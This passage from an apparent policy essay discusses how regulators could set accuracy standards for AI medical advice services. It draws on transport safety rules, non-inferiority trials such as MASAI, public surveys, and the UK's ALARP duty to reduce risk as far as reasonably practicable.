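Their duties and the fear of being sued probably make clinicians more careful, and measured error rates already reflect that care. Accountability also matters after a mistake, because somebody investigates, the patient may get compensation, and a dangerous doctor can be stopped from practising. Courts look at the individual case, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes their reluctance to accept population statistics as proof of what happened to one person. An AI operator therefore could not expect a low error rate to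 excuse a particular careless answer.

All this is a good reason to make someone legally answerable for an AI service, but not to demand fewer errors from the AI than from the nurse it replaces, if the errors do the same harm. The reply is strongest when nobody has properly measured the AI's error rate. Patients of an unfamiliar doctor can at least rely on the doctor's training and licence and on a complaints procedure, while users of an untested chatbot may have neither these protections nor a reliable estimate of its error rate. Whether the public would accept equal error rates is a separate question, which affects the margin a regulator should choose.

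### Why the baseline has to be updated

A baseline goes out of date as clinicians start to use AI themselves. In the fracture studies, doctors' sensitivity rose from 73% to 87% with AI assistance, and false alarms did not increase. An AI that found 80% of fractures on its own would beat the unaided doctors but miss about 50% more fractures than the assisted ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that junior clinicians gained most, 21 percentage points compared with 10 for senior ones, so the baseline may rise fastest where junior staff do most of the work.

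The legal standard could move in the same direction. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* raises the possibility that failing to use a high-performing AI could become a breach of the duty of care. A patient whose doctor would have used AI is worse off with an autonomous system that only matches a doctor working without AI.

Updating the human baseline is harder once doctors use AI. If they use the same model that the regulator is testing, they may copy its mistakes, and the AI will seem to match human performance partly because the doctors are following it. Doctors who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it, so a new test of unaided doctors could produce a lower standard than the old one. A regulator can guard against both problems by recording which tools clinicians used, measuring assisted and unassisted work separately, and keeping the required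 standard at or above the original baseline.

The British figures already need replacing. The general practice data come from 2013 and 2014, and the NHS 111 data from 2019 and 2020, all before the release of ChatGPT.

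## Deciding how far AI must match or beat the human baseline

Suppose the nurses on a telephone line recognise 90% of emergencies and an AI service recognises 89%. Whether the AI is good enough depends on the rule the regulator applies. The regulator could require it to be at least as safe as the nurses, to come within a stated margin of them, to beat them, or to reach a fixed target regardless of how the nurses perform. Transport regulators have long used the "at least as safe" rule, and have closed some loopholes in it that AI operators would also be tempted to use.

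### At least as safe as the system it replaces

French railway engineers call their version GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*). It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. French law now says "equivalent" instead of "as good" and applies the rule to metros, trams and some railways. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state body that oversees the safety of these systems, explains how to comply. The comparison must account for advances in engineering practice, so matching a 30-year-old tram is not enough if engineers have since learned to build safer ones.

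Because the rule concerns overall safety, a designer can offset a weakness in one part of a system with a strength in another. But a lower risk of hitting pedestrians cannot offset a higher risk of derailments or fires, which can injure many people at once. The designer also cannot count the injuries avoided when people take the tram instead of driving. STRMTG argues that counting them would inevitably lower the safety standards of new systems.

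Both restrictions would make sense for AI advice. An operator could not use a drop in isolated mistakes to offset a fault that repeats across all its users. It also could not count the benefit to people who would otherwise have had no advice, which is the main argument for allowing an AI that is worse than a nurse.

STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), which applies the rule to automated road transport, allows a new system to be compared only with one that does a comparable job in comparable conditions and has run for at least two years with a good record. A system with known safety failings can't serve as the reference. If no suitable reference exists, the developer has to analyse the risks in detail instead.

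European railway law also allows comparison with similar systems, which van Veen (2014) notes in *Is it safe enough?* assumes that the current situation is safe. That assumption often fails in medicine. By the American estimate given earlier, doctors miss or delay the diagnosis of more than 60% of spinal abscesses, and matching that rate would not justify approving an AI.

### Careful and competent drivers

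The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the UK's Transport Secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles, with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them. An AI advice service could meet the equivalent of the first aim and fail the second. It might make no more errors per call than nurses do, but attract so many more callers that its false alarms filled emergency departments.

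The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a June consultation document, proposed a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood, the minister responsible, said the government would ask Parliament to approve the final statement in 2027.

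The Department for Transport argued that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. A stricter British rule would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation, and this could delay self-driving vehicles that might save lives.

The department analysed 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence in a companion document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents thought the proposed standard implied accepting the current number of road deaths, and was unambitious for machines that can detect more than a human and never get distracted. RoSPA, the accident prevention charity, warned that overall comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and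 conditions. The draft partly addresses this, since any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The draft sets no numerical target because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful collision rates, and any such rates will be available only after the vehicles are on the road. Instead, it describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. This reasoning is weaker for AI advice, because a developer can put thousands of test cases to a chatbot in a day. A regulator of AI advice could therefore adopt the "careful and competent" standard and add numerical targets to it.

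### How a non-inferiority margin works

No test can prove that two error rates are exactly equal. Medical researchers therefore decide in advance how much worse than the comparator a new treatment can be and still be acceptable. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. To compare the AI service with the nurse line, the steps would be as follows.

1. Choose the outcome and the comparator, here the share of emergencies that the nurses recognise (90%).
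2. Fix the margin before anyone sees the results, here at 3 percentage points.
3. Test both on comparable patients, and subtract the nurses' sensitivity from the AI's.
4. Calculate the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results.
5. Declare the AI non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above −3 points.

The table shows four possible results for nurses who recognise 90%. All the figures are assumed.

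| AI's sensitivity | Emergencies in each group | Difference in points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 500 | −1 (−4.8 to +2.8) | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 89% | 2,000 | −1 (−2.9 to +0.9) | Non-inferior |
| 88% | 10,000 | −2 (−2.9 to −1.1) | Non-inferior, but worse |
| 93% | 2,000 | +3 (+1.3 to +4.7) | Better |

The developer of the AI in the top row could truthfully report "no significant difference" from nurses, even though the AI might be almost 5 points worse. The AI in the third row is almost certainly worse than the nurses but still passes, because "non-inferior" only means that the AI is not worse by more than the margin. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of margin.

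One way to choose the permitted shortfall is to work out how many deaths it would allow. In the earlier example of a service with ten million users, people asked 4 million urgent questions a year, and 1 in 200 wrong answers to them led to a death. A shortfall of 3 percentage points would mean 120,000 more wrong answers and 600 more deaths a year. That would be hard to defend unless patients got something substantial in return, such as a much shorter wait. If the only gain is that the AI costs the operator less, patients have no reason to accept any shortfall.

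Margins can also add up. If a regulator compares each new AI with the previous one and allows a 3-point drop each time, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 81% in three generations without any system failing its test. Comparing every generation with the original human baseline prevents this.

### Two medical precedents

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the images. It checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and advises the patient to see an eye specialist or to come back for screening in a year. Its main trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, had preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The researchers recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse results from 819.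 Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

IDx-DR met both targets, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below 85%. A regulator who sets a target has to specify whether the measured value or the whole interval must exceed it. The trial had no group of clinicians doing the same job, and compared the AI with expert readers who had better images. A fixed target is simple and doesn't change with the human baseline, but meeting it doesn't show whether patients are better off than before.

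The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually two radiologists read those with the highest score while one read the rest.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include some tumours that the screening missed. The researchers would accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the final result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

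At the standard group's rate, a 20% margin allows only about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. In return, radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The final result also removed much of the worry about the margin, because sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%) and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, the trial tested software that works with radiologists, so it provides little evidence for using AI that advises patients alone.

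### What patients and doctors ask for

The researchers who designed these trials chose the standards with regulators or among themselves. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, instead asked the people affected. In 2025 they posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. For each of three tasks, respondents read how well humans currently perform and stated how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer needlessly. The tasks were chest pain triage, sore throat triage and detecting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity).

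| Chest pain triage | Nurse | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Needless referrals, out of 100 patients who need none | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted the AI to outperform humans on the other two tasks. With these response rates, the survey gives only a rough idea of what Swedes think, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also gave up nothing by asking for perfection, and they might have answered differently if a stricter standard had meant waiting another two years for the service.

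People set high standards for human care too. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch GPs, most would accept missing 0.1% to 1.0% of cases of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The estimated miss rate at the time was 0.5% to 5.0%. These GPs wanted better results than their own profession was getting, so what looks like a double standard for AI may partly be dissatisfaction with current care.

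People who had time to discuss the question set a somewhat lower bar. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops that the polling company held for the Health Foundation, a charity, in March and April 2026. The 78 participants, in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, generally expected an AI tool to do no worse than the clinician who would normally do the task, "given enough time in a real-world setting". If the quoted phrase means that the clinician has enough time, the standard is higher than it sounds, because many patients see a clinician who is rushed.

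Participants put safety before speed, and valued shorter waits only if the AI was accurate and humans oversaw it. They would accept lighter rules for administrative tasks than for diagnosis. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the same workshops and on polling, also found that support for AI depends on strong safeguards.

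Lowering the error limit for AI would not be enough to satisfy many people, because they also want safeguards that accuracy does not provide. In Denmark, Ploug and colleagues (2021) found that the public cared most that a physician remained ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, then that the AI's advice could be explained, and then that the AI had passed tests for discrimination.

### Why sensitivity and specificity belong together

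In a survey, the Swedish public wanted an AI that misses nothing. Rasmus Arvidsson, the survey's lead author, points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI that called everyone sick would meet this standard but be useless.

A triage system in effect gives each patient a score and refers those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more emergencies but sends more healthy people to hospital, and it does not make the AI any better at telling the two groups apart. The table shows the results for one imaginary AI as its developer lowers the cutoff. It assumes that 500 of 10,000 callers have an emergency and that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

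| Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Extra needless referrals for each extra emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50 | 1,900 | |
| 95% | 68% | 25 | 3,000 | 44 |
| 99% | 42% | 5 | 5,500 | 125 |
| 99.9% | 17% | 0.5 | 7,900 | about 530 |

At 99.9% sensitivity, the AI sends 8,400 of the 10,000 callers to hospital. If local hospitals can see only 4,000 of them promptly, people with real emergencies wait in the same queue as everyone else, and some may die there. The AI would miss almost no emergencies, but patients could be worse off than at 95% sensitivity.

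This AI would exceed the Swedish physicians' standard of 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity. It could not meet the public's standard, because at 50% specificity it would still miss about 2% of emergencies. Only a better AI could come closer, but a limit on sensitivity alone gives the developer no reason to build one, because the developer can meet that limit more easily by moving the cutoff.

When a survey asks about sensitivity and specificity separately, people's answers can also contradict the choices they make between whole systems. Chu, Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 161 radiologists in 2020 for *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* (2023). Most wanted a sensitivity of at least 90%, and 55% wanted a specificity of at least 95%. But when they had to rank whole systems, their favourite had 99% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A regulator would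 probably get more useful answers by asking people to choose between whole systems, with the number of missed cases and false alarms stated for each.

A comparative standard therefore has to specify two values. For example, it could require an AI to recognise at least as many emergencies as the nurses, within a narrow margin, and make no more needless referrals. If the AI did better than the nurses on one measure but worse on the other, a separate judgement would be needed about how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

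### When a worse service is better than none

Some people who ask a chatbot about a symptom could not have spoken to a nurse, so their alternative is their own judgement. In *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, 91 people without medical training judged 45 fictitious cases. They recognised 67.5% of the emergencies, with a specificity of 89.6%. An AI with similar specificity that recognised 80% would be clearly worse than nurses who recognise 90%, but it would help anyone who has no nurse to ask.

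Whether it helps overall depends on how many of its users it draws away from the nurses. The break-even point is

share who would otherwise have reached a nurse = (AI − alone) ÷ (nurse − alone) = (80 − 67.5) ÷ (90 − 67.5) = 56%

The AI increases the number of emergencies recognised if fewer than 56% of its users would otherwise have reached a nurse. The 56% is only an illustration, because the 80% and 90% are assumed and judging a written case is different from judging one's own chest pain at night. Arvidsson and colleagues argue more generally that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it saves resources and gives more people access to care.

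The French rule would forbid this calculation, and its reason applies to health services too, because a service that could use its own waiting lists to justify a poor AI would have less incentive to shorten them. The share can also change after approval. If managers close the nurse line because the AI handles most calls, everyone who used to reach a nurse gets worse advice, and the calculation that justified the AI no longer holds.

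A regulator that allows a worse service may also have to answer for its mistakes. Someone whose heart attack the AI missed could point out that the regulator knew a nurse would have been more likely to recognise it. The regulator's best defence would be that no nurse was available to that person. This suggests allowing a worse AI only where it adds to existing services, and only if it tells users that a nurse would be more reliable and how to reach one.

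### Equal or clearly better

The case for requiring an AI to perform as well as the working service it replaces is that no patient loses by the change. Patients benefit from getting the same quality of advice sooner, and every year spent waiting for a superior system denies them that benefit. Equal performance is also a standard that people can understand and measure, whereas they may disagree about how much better "clearly better" means. The Department for Transport made much the same case for self-driving cars. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

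The case for requiring AI to beat the human baseline, not just match it, is that a lead provides a margin of safety against two problems. First, an AI that equals nurses in a test may do worse with real callers. If performance typically drops by 4 points between the test and real calls, the AI has to beat the nurses by 4 points in the test to equal them in use. Second, an AI can repeat one error across all its users, so the same average error rate carries a larger risk of disaster.

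Self-driving cars suggest that AI can sometimes clearly beat the human baseline. The consultation document cites research by the American operator Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that such results would carry over to London's complicated streets. The same doubt applies to AI advice that a developer tests in one health system and sells in another.

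Trust is another reason to require AI to clearly beat the human baseline, because patients don't benefit from advice they ignore. The consultation document cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that setting a standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support for self-driving vehicles. But greater accuracy can't always make up for distrust. Suppose that nurses recognise 90% of emergencies and 95% of callers follow their advice, so about 86% of callers with an emergency go to hospital on a nurse's advice. If only 85% of callers follow the AI's advice, no more than 85% of those with an emergency will go, even if the AI recognises every emergency. In that situation, the operator would do better to have a nurse confirm the urgent cases than to try to raise the AI's sensitivity by another percentage point.

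### The cost of waiting for a better system

The choice between "equal" and "clearly better" also depends on how soon a better system will arrive. The nurse in the Swedish survey recognises 84% of chest pain emergencies. Suppose an AI available now recognises 88%, another that recognises 95% will be ready in two years, and both make as many needless referrals as the nurse. For a service that handles 100,000 of these emergencies a year, rejecting the first AI means missing 4,000 more a year, or 8,000 by the time the second arrives.

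Approving the first AI could also delay the better one. The developer has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, and hospitals that have just installed one system may be slow to replace it. Each year of delay would mean 7,000 more missed emergencies, the difference between catching 88% and catching 95%. If early approval delayed the better AI by more than about 14 months, it would do more harm than good.

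A regulator can avoid much of this loss by approving the first AI for a limited period and announcing the stricter standard that will apply afterwards. Patients get the 88% system now, and the developer knows it will lose its approval unless it meets the stricter standard. If the AI available now recognised only 80%, patients who can reach the nurse would lose nothing by waiting, and the only reason to approve it early would be to help those who can't.

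## Reducing the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable

An AI service can make fewer errors than nurses, stay within every limit on risk and still be more dangerous than it needs to be. Suppose the service recognises 91% of emergencies and nurses recognise 90%, but adding a rule that costs almost nothing would raise the service's rate to 93%. If British safety law applied to the service, the operator would have to add the rule.

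The duty to reduce risk is separate from the limits on risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for nuclear inspectors, explains that operators must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), whatever the size of the risk. An operator that has done everything reasonably practicable has therefore met the duty, but the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

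### The test from a mining case

The test for what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that supporting every roadway would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if it showed "a gross disproportion between them". The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

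The judgment, as quoted in Bampton's *ALARP*, also required the owner to make this comparison before the accident. An AI operator therefore could not wait for a death and then work out that the missing safeguard would have been too expensive. Cost also counts for less as the risk grows, according to another passage, which appears in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators.

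The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made the duty general. Employers must protect their employees (section 2) and everyone else their work affects (section 3) "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in practice means the same as ALARP. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and HSE relies on *Edwards*. But SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a civil claim for compensation, decided 25 years before the Act.

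The European Commission thought the British wording was too lenient and took the UK to the EU's Court of Justice. It argued that a 1989 directive made employers responsible for workers' safety in all but exceptional circumstances. In 2007 the court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that the wording breached the directive. ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, also saw a "glaring discrepancy" between British and EU law, and thought HSE had political reasons for not raising it in court.

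### Good practice before calculation

In most cases HSE's inspectors do not calculate anything. They compare an operator's precautions with good practice, which means the standards HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists the main sources, including HSE's own codes and guidance, British and international standards, and the established habits of an industry. The procedure is:

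1. Find the good practice that applies to the hazard.
2. Adopt it as a minimum.
3. List the further measures that would reduce the risk.
4. Adopt each of them unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE's now-withdrawn guide to major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, phrased the last two steps as questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

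Good practice is a lower standard than best practice, and HSE tells its staff not to enforce a standard merely because a few exceptionally careful companies have adopted it. A new technology may have no established good practice of its own, in which case the operator follows whatever existing practice is relevant and works out the rest from first principles. AI advice is partly in this position. Nobody has settled how often a chatbot should hand over to a nurse, but existing triage protocols list symptoms that need an ambulance, and these apply equally to a chatbot.

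If several measures are reasonably practicable, the operator must adopt all of them and cannot choose a much cheaper option that protects people less. ONR expects operators to begin with the safest option and justify each step down from it. Starting from the cheapest would make every improvement look like an extra expense.

ONR also ignores whether an operator can afford a measure, so a start-up would have to meet the same standard as a large company. It does count lost profit as a cost. Any risk the measure transfers to other people also counts against it, as far as the operator controls that risk. For example, if an AI service sends more callers to hospital to avoid missing emergencies, the harm from longer queues there reduces the benefit.

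### How much an operator has to spend

When it isn't obvious whether a measure is reasonably practicable, the operator can express both its cost and its safety benefit in money. The value of preventing a fatality is the sum a government assigns in appraisals to reducing many small risks that add up to one expected death. For example, a measure that reduces the annual risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people prevents one expected death a year. The value is not a price for any particular person's life. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of such values so that departments treat similar risks consistently.

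HSE used about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. The Department for Transport's equivalent for road deaths has since passed £2 million, which serves as a round figure here. The calculation is

disproportion factor = cost of the measure per death prevented ÷ value of preventing a fatality

Under the ALARP duty, an operator may have to adopt a safety measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, which would be a reason to reject it in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The courts have not said what ratio of cost to benefit counts as "gross" disproportion, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s, which ONR still cites.

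| People at risk | Disproportion factor | Cost per death prevented, at £2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | £4 million |
| Workers | up to 3 | up to £6 million |
| Public, high risk | 10 | £20 million |

An operator could therefore refuse a safeguard that costs £5 million for each death it prevents if the risk to the public was already low, but not if the risk was close to the upper limit. Likewise, if bad advice puts one group, such as callers with limited English, at much higher risk than others, the operator may have to provide a nurse check for that group even where the cost would be grossly disproportionate for everyone else.

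HSE expects operators to test how the result changes with the assumptions, particularly when they use the analysis to reject a measure. Its withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites warned that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by ten times or more. A tenfold error could mean that a calculated factor of 3 is really 0.3 or 30. The same guidance told inspectors to treat factors of 1 and 2 as about the same and to require the measure for both.

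HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. The lower rate for benefits favours measures whose benefits last, such as a better system for detecting faults.

### Using the test to remove a safeguard

Some operators might want to use the same comparison to justify removing a safeguard they already have. Suppose a nurse checks every reply in which an AI service tells a caller to wait, at a cost of £5 million a year, and the checks prevent one death a year. The operator might argue that stopping the checks would save a lot of money for a small increase in risk.

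HSE does not allow cost-benefit analysis to "undermine existing standards and good practice", and does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides. It told inspectors of major-hazard sites that controls should be relaxed only in exceptional cases, such as when a substance turns out to be far less toxic than previously thought. One reason for this caution is that an operator who already runs a safeguard has shown that it is practicable. Another is that removing ten safeguards one at a time could make the service much more dangerous, even if each removal has only a small effect on risk.

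HSE allows companies to relax controls in some cases. A company that has chosen to do more than good practice requires may return to good practice if that is still ALARP. HSE also accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a risk is significantly lower than previously thought. The operator in the example could make such a case with the nurses' records. If the nurses had once corrected 50 dangerous replies a month and now corrected almost none, the model might have improved enough for the operator to do without them. The operator would first have to rule out the possibility that the nurses had started to trust the model too much.

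### Rules for medical devices and NHS software

Medical device manufacturers already have a duty to reduce risk, including in software they intend for diagnosis or treatment. The international standard ISO 14971 requires them to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep monitoring the product after sale. It ranks safe design first, protective measures second and warnings third. It leaves each manufacturer's top management to set the policy for deciding how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could sell similar chatbots with very different error limits and both comply.

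The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without making the balance of benefit and risk worse, and it doesn't mention cost. Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because a manufacturer could refuse a safeguard only if it made the product less useful, for instance by adding so many questions that callers hung up. But companies can't spend without limit, and the regulation sets no point at which they can stop spending. Manufacturers presumably weigh cost anyway, and inspectors can challenge the calculation more easily if they can see it.

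In England, the NHS has two standards for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each party must keep a hazard log, appoint a clinician to oversee the work, and write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough. Under the example risk matrix in the guidance, some fairly low risks are acceptable once the cost of reducing them further outweighs the benefit. That amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, which is more lenient than HSE's test. NHS England was reviewing both standards in 2025.

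A general-purpose chatbot that people use at home can fall outside all of these rules if its developer does not intend it for medical use and the NHS does not supply it. HSE (2026) expects employers to manage the risks of AI in their workplaces, but requiring developers to reduce the risk to people who ask a chatbot about their health would extend the duty.

### A study of AI that inspects welds

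*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to an AI model. Three of its five authors have HSE affiliations. The model uses X-ray images to classify welds as sound or as having one of three defects: cracking, porosity (gas bubbles) or lack of penetration, where the metal has not filled the joint. If the model passes a defective weld as sound, a pipe or pressure vessel may later leak or rupture.

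The researchers define the risk of using a model as the expected cost of acting on its outputs:

model risk = sum over all true states and outputs of (chance of the state × chance of that output in that state × cost of the combination)

A model whose outputs nobody acts on therefore has no risk, however inaccurate it is.

The model was right on 231 of 246 test images (94%). It passed 9 of the 169 defective welds as sound, 2 with cracks and 7 with porosity. It recognised all 60 cases of lack of penetration, but the researchers still estimated a miss rate of about 1.6% for this defect, because their statistical method starts by treating every output as equally likely and then updates on the test results.

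They then compared three ways of working. An inspector could check every image, the model could decide alone, or an inspector could check only the images the model flagged for cracking or lack of penetration (the hybrid). Each inspection cost £350 and repairs cost £500 to £3,000. The cost of a failure was uncertain, but averaged nearly £100,000 for lack of penetration, half that for cracking and a tenth of that for porosity. The table shows the expected cost per image.

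| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector cancels most needless repairs. For each of the three types of defect, the inspector alone is cheapest, because the model occasionally passes a bad weld and the resulting failure is very expensive. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

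For cracking and lack of penetration, the hybrid costs even more than the model alone. The inspector charges £350 to confirm alarms that are nearly always right, and never sees the defects that the model passed as sound. Similarly, a nurse who checks only the callers whom an AI service rates as urgent would reduce needless referrals but could not catch an emergency that the service had missed.

The researchers also calculated what further testing of the model would be worth. They took the expected cost of the best choice on present knowledge and subtracted the expected cost if they could learn the model's true reliability before choosing. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, the difference was £5,107, which is the most an operator should pay for more testing. The model had made no mistakes on this defect, but testing is still valuable because the best choice depends on how rare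 the misses are. Using the study's costs, the model alone would be cheaper than the inspector if it missed fewer than about 0.4% of these defects. For sound welds, further testing was worth nothing because no likely result would change the decision.

The study assumes that inspectors are perfect, which matters a great deal to anyone copying the method. Di Francesco and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but say it sets the hardest standard for the model to beat. If inspectors missed more than about 4% of cracks, using the model alone would be cheaper than using inspectors for cracked welds.

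The study also prices all harm in money without a disproportion factor, and treats the risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. HSE's test could give the opposite answer. For 1,000 welds, of which 10% are defective, with the three defects equally common, the hybrid costs about £391,000 and having the inspector check every weld costs £500,000, so the study's method favours the hybrid. Compared with the hybrid, the inspector adds about £290,000 in inspections and repairs and avoids about £180,000 in expected failures, so the cost is 1.6 times the benefit. If those failures mostly harmed the public, the inspector would have to check every weld even under HSE's lowest disproportion factor of 2.

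### Measures that reduce errors in AI advice

ONR prefers operators to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it, and only then to control it. It also prefers engineered protection to procedures that staff must remember to follow. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply similar thinking to the most capable AI systems. They criticise safety cases that rest mainly on tests at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

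For AI advice, this order puts switching to a better model first. An operator who switched from the worst system in the NOHARM study to the best would avoid nearly nine in ten cases of potential severe harm, at least on the difficult questions in that test. Few other measures are likely to achieve as much.

An escalation rule, applied outside the model, sends anyone who reports certain symptoms to emergency care, whatever the model answers. Fixed rules have a drawback. NHS 111 call handlers, who follow scripted questions, missed fewer serious cases than clinicians did, but only by rating far more people as urgent. A rule also fails if the caller never mentions the symptom, so the service has to ask about it.

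The operator can also let the model decline to answer when it is unsure. If the small model that was asked each exam question eight times had answered only when all eight replies agreed, it would have declined 41% of the questions and still been wrong on more than one in eight of the rest. Abstaining therefore doesn't remove the errors a model makes confidently. It also protects patients only if someone else takes over when the model declines.

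Clinician review can catch some of the confident errors, provided the clinician does not simply follow the AI. A nurse should therefore record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and review some of the callers the AI told to wait.

These measures overlap, so an operator cannot simply add their benefits together. Suppose a service misses 100 emergencies a year, and that an escalation rule alone would catch 60, nurse review alone would catch 50, and both together would catch 80. Once the rule is in place, nurse review catches only 20 more, so each extra emergency caught costs two and a half times as much as it would without the rule. In its guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE dealt with this by comparing every option and combination of options with the same starting point. The operator may still have to add nurse review, but should calculate its benefit with the rule already in place.

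### When a safer model comes out

An operator who has done everything reasonably practicable may have more to do once a safer model comes out. But HSE's staff guide lists the belief that ALARP means continually raising standards as a fallacy. New technology becomes compulsory only if adopting it would not cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. An old plant may therefore never have to match a new one, although its operator should consider partial upgrades. ONR may also accept that an ageing plant is not worth improving, typically if it is certain to close within ten years.

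Replacing a model is much easier than rebuilding a reactor, so an old model will usually stop being ALARP much sooner than an old plant. But the operator still has to test the new model, connect it to other systems and retrain staff, and the new model may have faults that the old one didn't. For a time, the operator could use the new model for urgent questions and keep the old one for the rest.

The benefit may also be short-lived. Suppose switching costs £3 million and the new model would prevent one death a year. If the operator keeps it for a year, the cost per death prevented is £3 million, a disproportion factor of 1.5. If a better model replaces it after six months, the cost per death prevented doubles and the factor rises to 3. An operator whose risk is already low could then reasonably wait for the next model.

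But an operator could make the same argument about every new model and never switch. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a review at fixed dates, perhaps every six months, in which the operator compares its model with the safest one available. The difference in safety would grow with each generation skipped, until the cost of switching was clearly no longer disproportionate to the safety gained. The operator would also have to act between reviews if new evidence showed that its current model was more dangerous than it had believed.

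### Whether the test is too vague for software

Engineers complain that the test is vague, even in industries that have used it for decades. Miller, an engineer, argues that the law is open to interpretation and that major accidents are too rare to produce much case law, so unscientific methods have spread almost unchallenged. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025) recorded complaints that confusion over "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce's chair, Fingleton (2025), blamed a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. A health regulator would face the same pressure to avoid risk, because the news would report deaths caused by AI advice but not the deaths it prevented.

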